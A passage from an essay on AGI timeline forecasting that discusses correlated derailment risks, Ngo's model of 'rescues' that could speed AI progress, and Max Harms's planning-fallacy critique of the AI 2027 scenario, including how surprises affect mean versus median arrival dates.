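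Risks can also be correlated because they share a cause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect rapid progress towards AGI to make both war and regulation more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that progress becomes frightening. If it does, war and regulation each have a 50% chance of causing a derailment. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each risk is then 30% on average, which matches Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates. Multiplying the averages gives a 49% chance of avoiding both, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 53%. The difference is modest, but the correlation also makes a derailment most likely in the futures where the technology is advancing fastest.

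### Surprises that help

Christiano questioned whether war belonged on the list as a separate step. He saw the 70% as an adjustment for one consideration that lengthens timelines, and thought the list should also include considerations that shorten them. In his view, disruptions usually slow technology but also add uncertainty, which tends to raise very small probabilities.

Ngo turned this into a calculation. Let *a* be the chance that AGI is on track without anything extreme happening, *d* the chance that something derails it if it is on track, and *r* the chance that something rescues it if it is not. Then

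P(AGI by 2043) = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × r.

He suggested three possible rescues: an international race, scientific breakthroughs from an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of succeeding, *r* is about 14%. With the original values for the other factors, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each, the estimate is still about 3%.

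Sanders agreed that including such rescues would give much higher numbers, and called it "very reasonable to do so". Ngo himself raised the best counterargument, which is that if AGI is only 1% likely to be on track, it is probably decades behind schedule in most futures, so a rescue would have to speed AGI up by far more years than a derailment would have to delay it. A race between governments might bring AGI forward from 2047 to 2042, but it would be much less likely to bring it forward from 2080 to 2042.

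Rescues and derailments matter equally when *a* is 50% and *d* equals *r*. When *a* is the original 1%, a 0.7% chance of rescue would cancel out all five social risks. When *a* is 90%, derailments matter nine times as much as rescues of the same probability, because a high forecast of fast progress has much more room to fall than to rise.

A single event can also have effects that delay AI and effects that speed it up. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips, but it might also lead governments to spend far more on AI, as wartime governments did on other technologies. Grunewald thought there might be a 20% chance that an invasion would make AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war came early enough for new factories to replace the lost ones.

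### The planning fallacy and *AI 2027*

People tend to underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine each step going to plan, an error psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, applied this criticism to *AI 2027* soon after it appeared. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had built the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. Because any particular surprise is unlikely, the scenario included hardly any, although some would occur in a real period of several years. Harms mentioned tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan, a criminal chief executive and drastic legislation. He wrote that some surprises could speed AI up, but not by as much as others could slow it down.

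Harms noted that the forecasters knew their story was unrealistically smooth, and that its date was closer to the peak of their distributions than to the median. His criticism applies mainly to readers who mistake the most likely single story for a forecast.

Harms argues that surprises delay more than they hasten, which is true of the average wait but not necessarily of the median. Suppose a milestone is two years away. A surprise can bring it forward by at most two years, but a war could delay it by ten. Even when surprises are equally strong, doubling the pace of progress brings the milestone forward by one year, while halving the pace delays it by two. If the two are equally likely, the average wait rises from 2 years to 2.5, the mean of 1 and 4. The median doesn't have to move later, because the milestone still arrives early in half of the futures and late in the other half. It moves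 later only if delays are more common than speedups, which Harms' argument about their size doesn't establish.

Recent history only partly supports his view. Algorithmic progress exceeded Cotra's forecast and investment exceeded the superforecasters', while the pauses of 2026 caused delays of days or weeks. The surprises so far have therefore mostly sped up AI, but they came in years without a great-power war or a depression, the kinds of event that could cause the longest delays.

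The balance also depends on how far away the milestone is. If a forecaster expects transformative AI in 2060, a research breakthrough or a race between governments could bring it forward by decades. *AI 2027* placed its most dramatic events less than three years after its publication, so faster progress could have brought them forward only a little.
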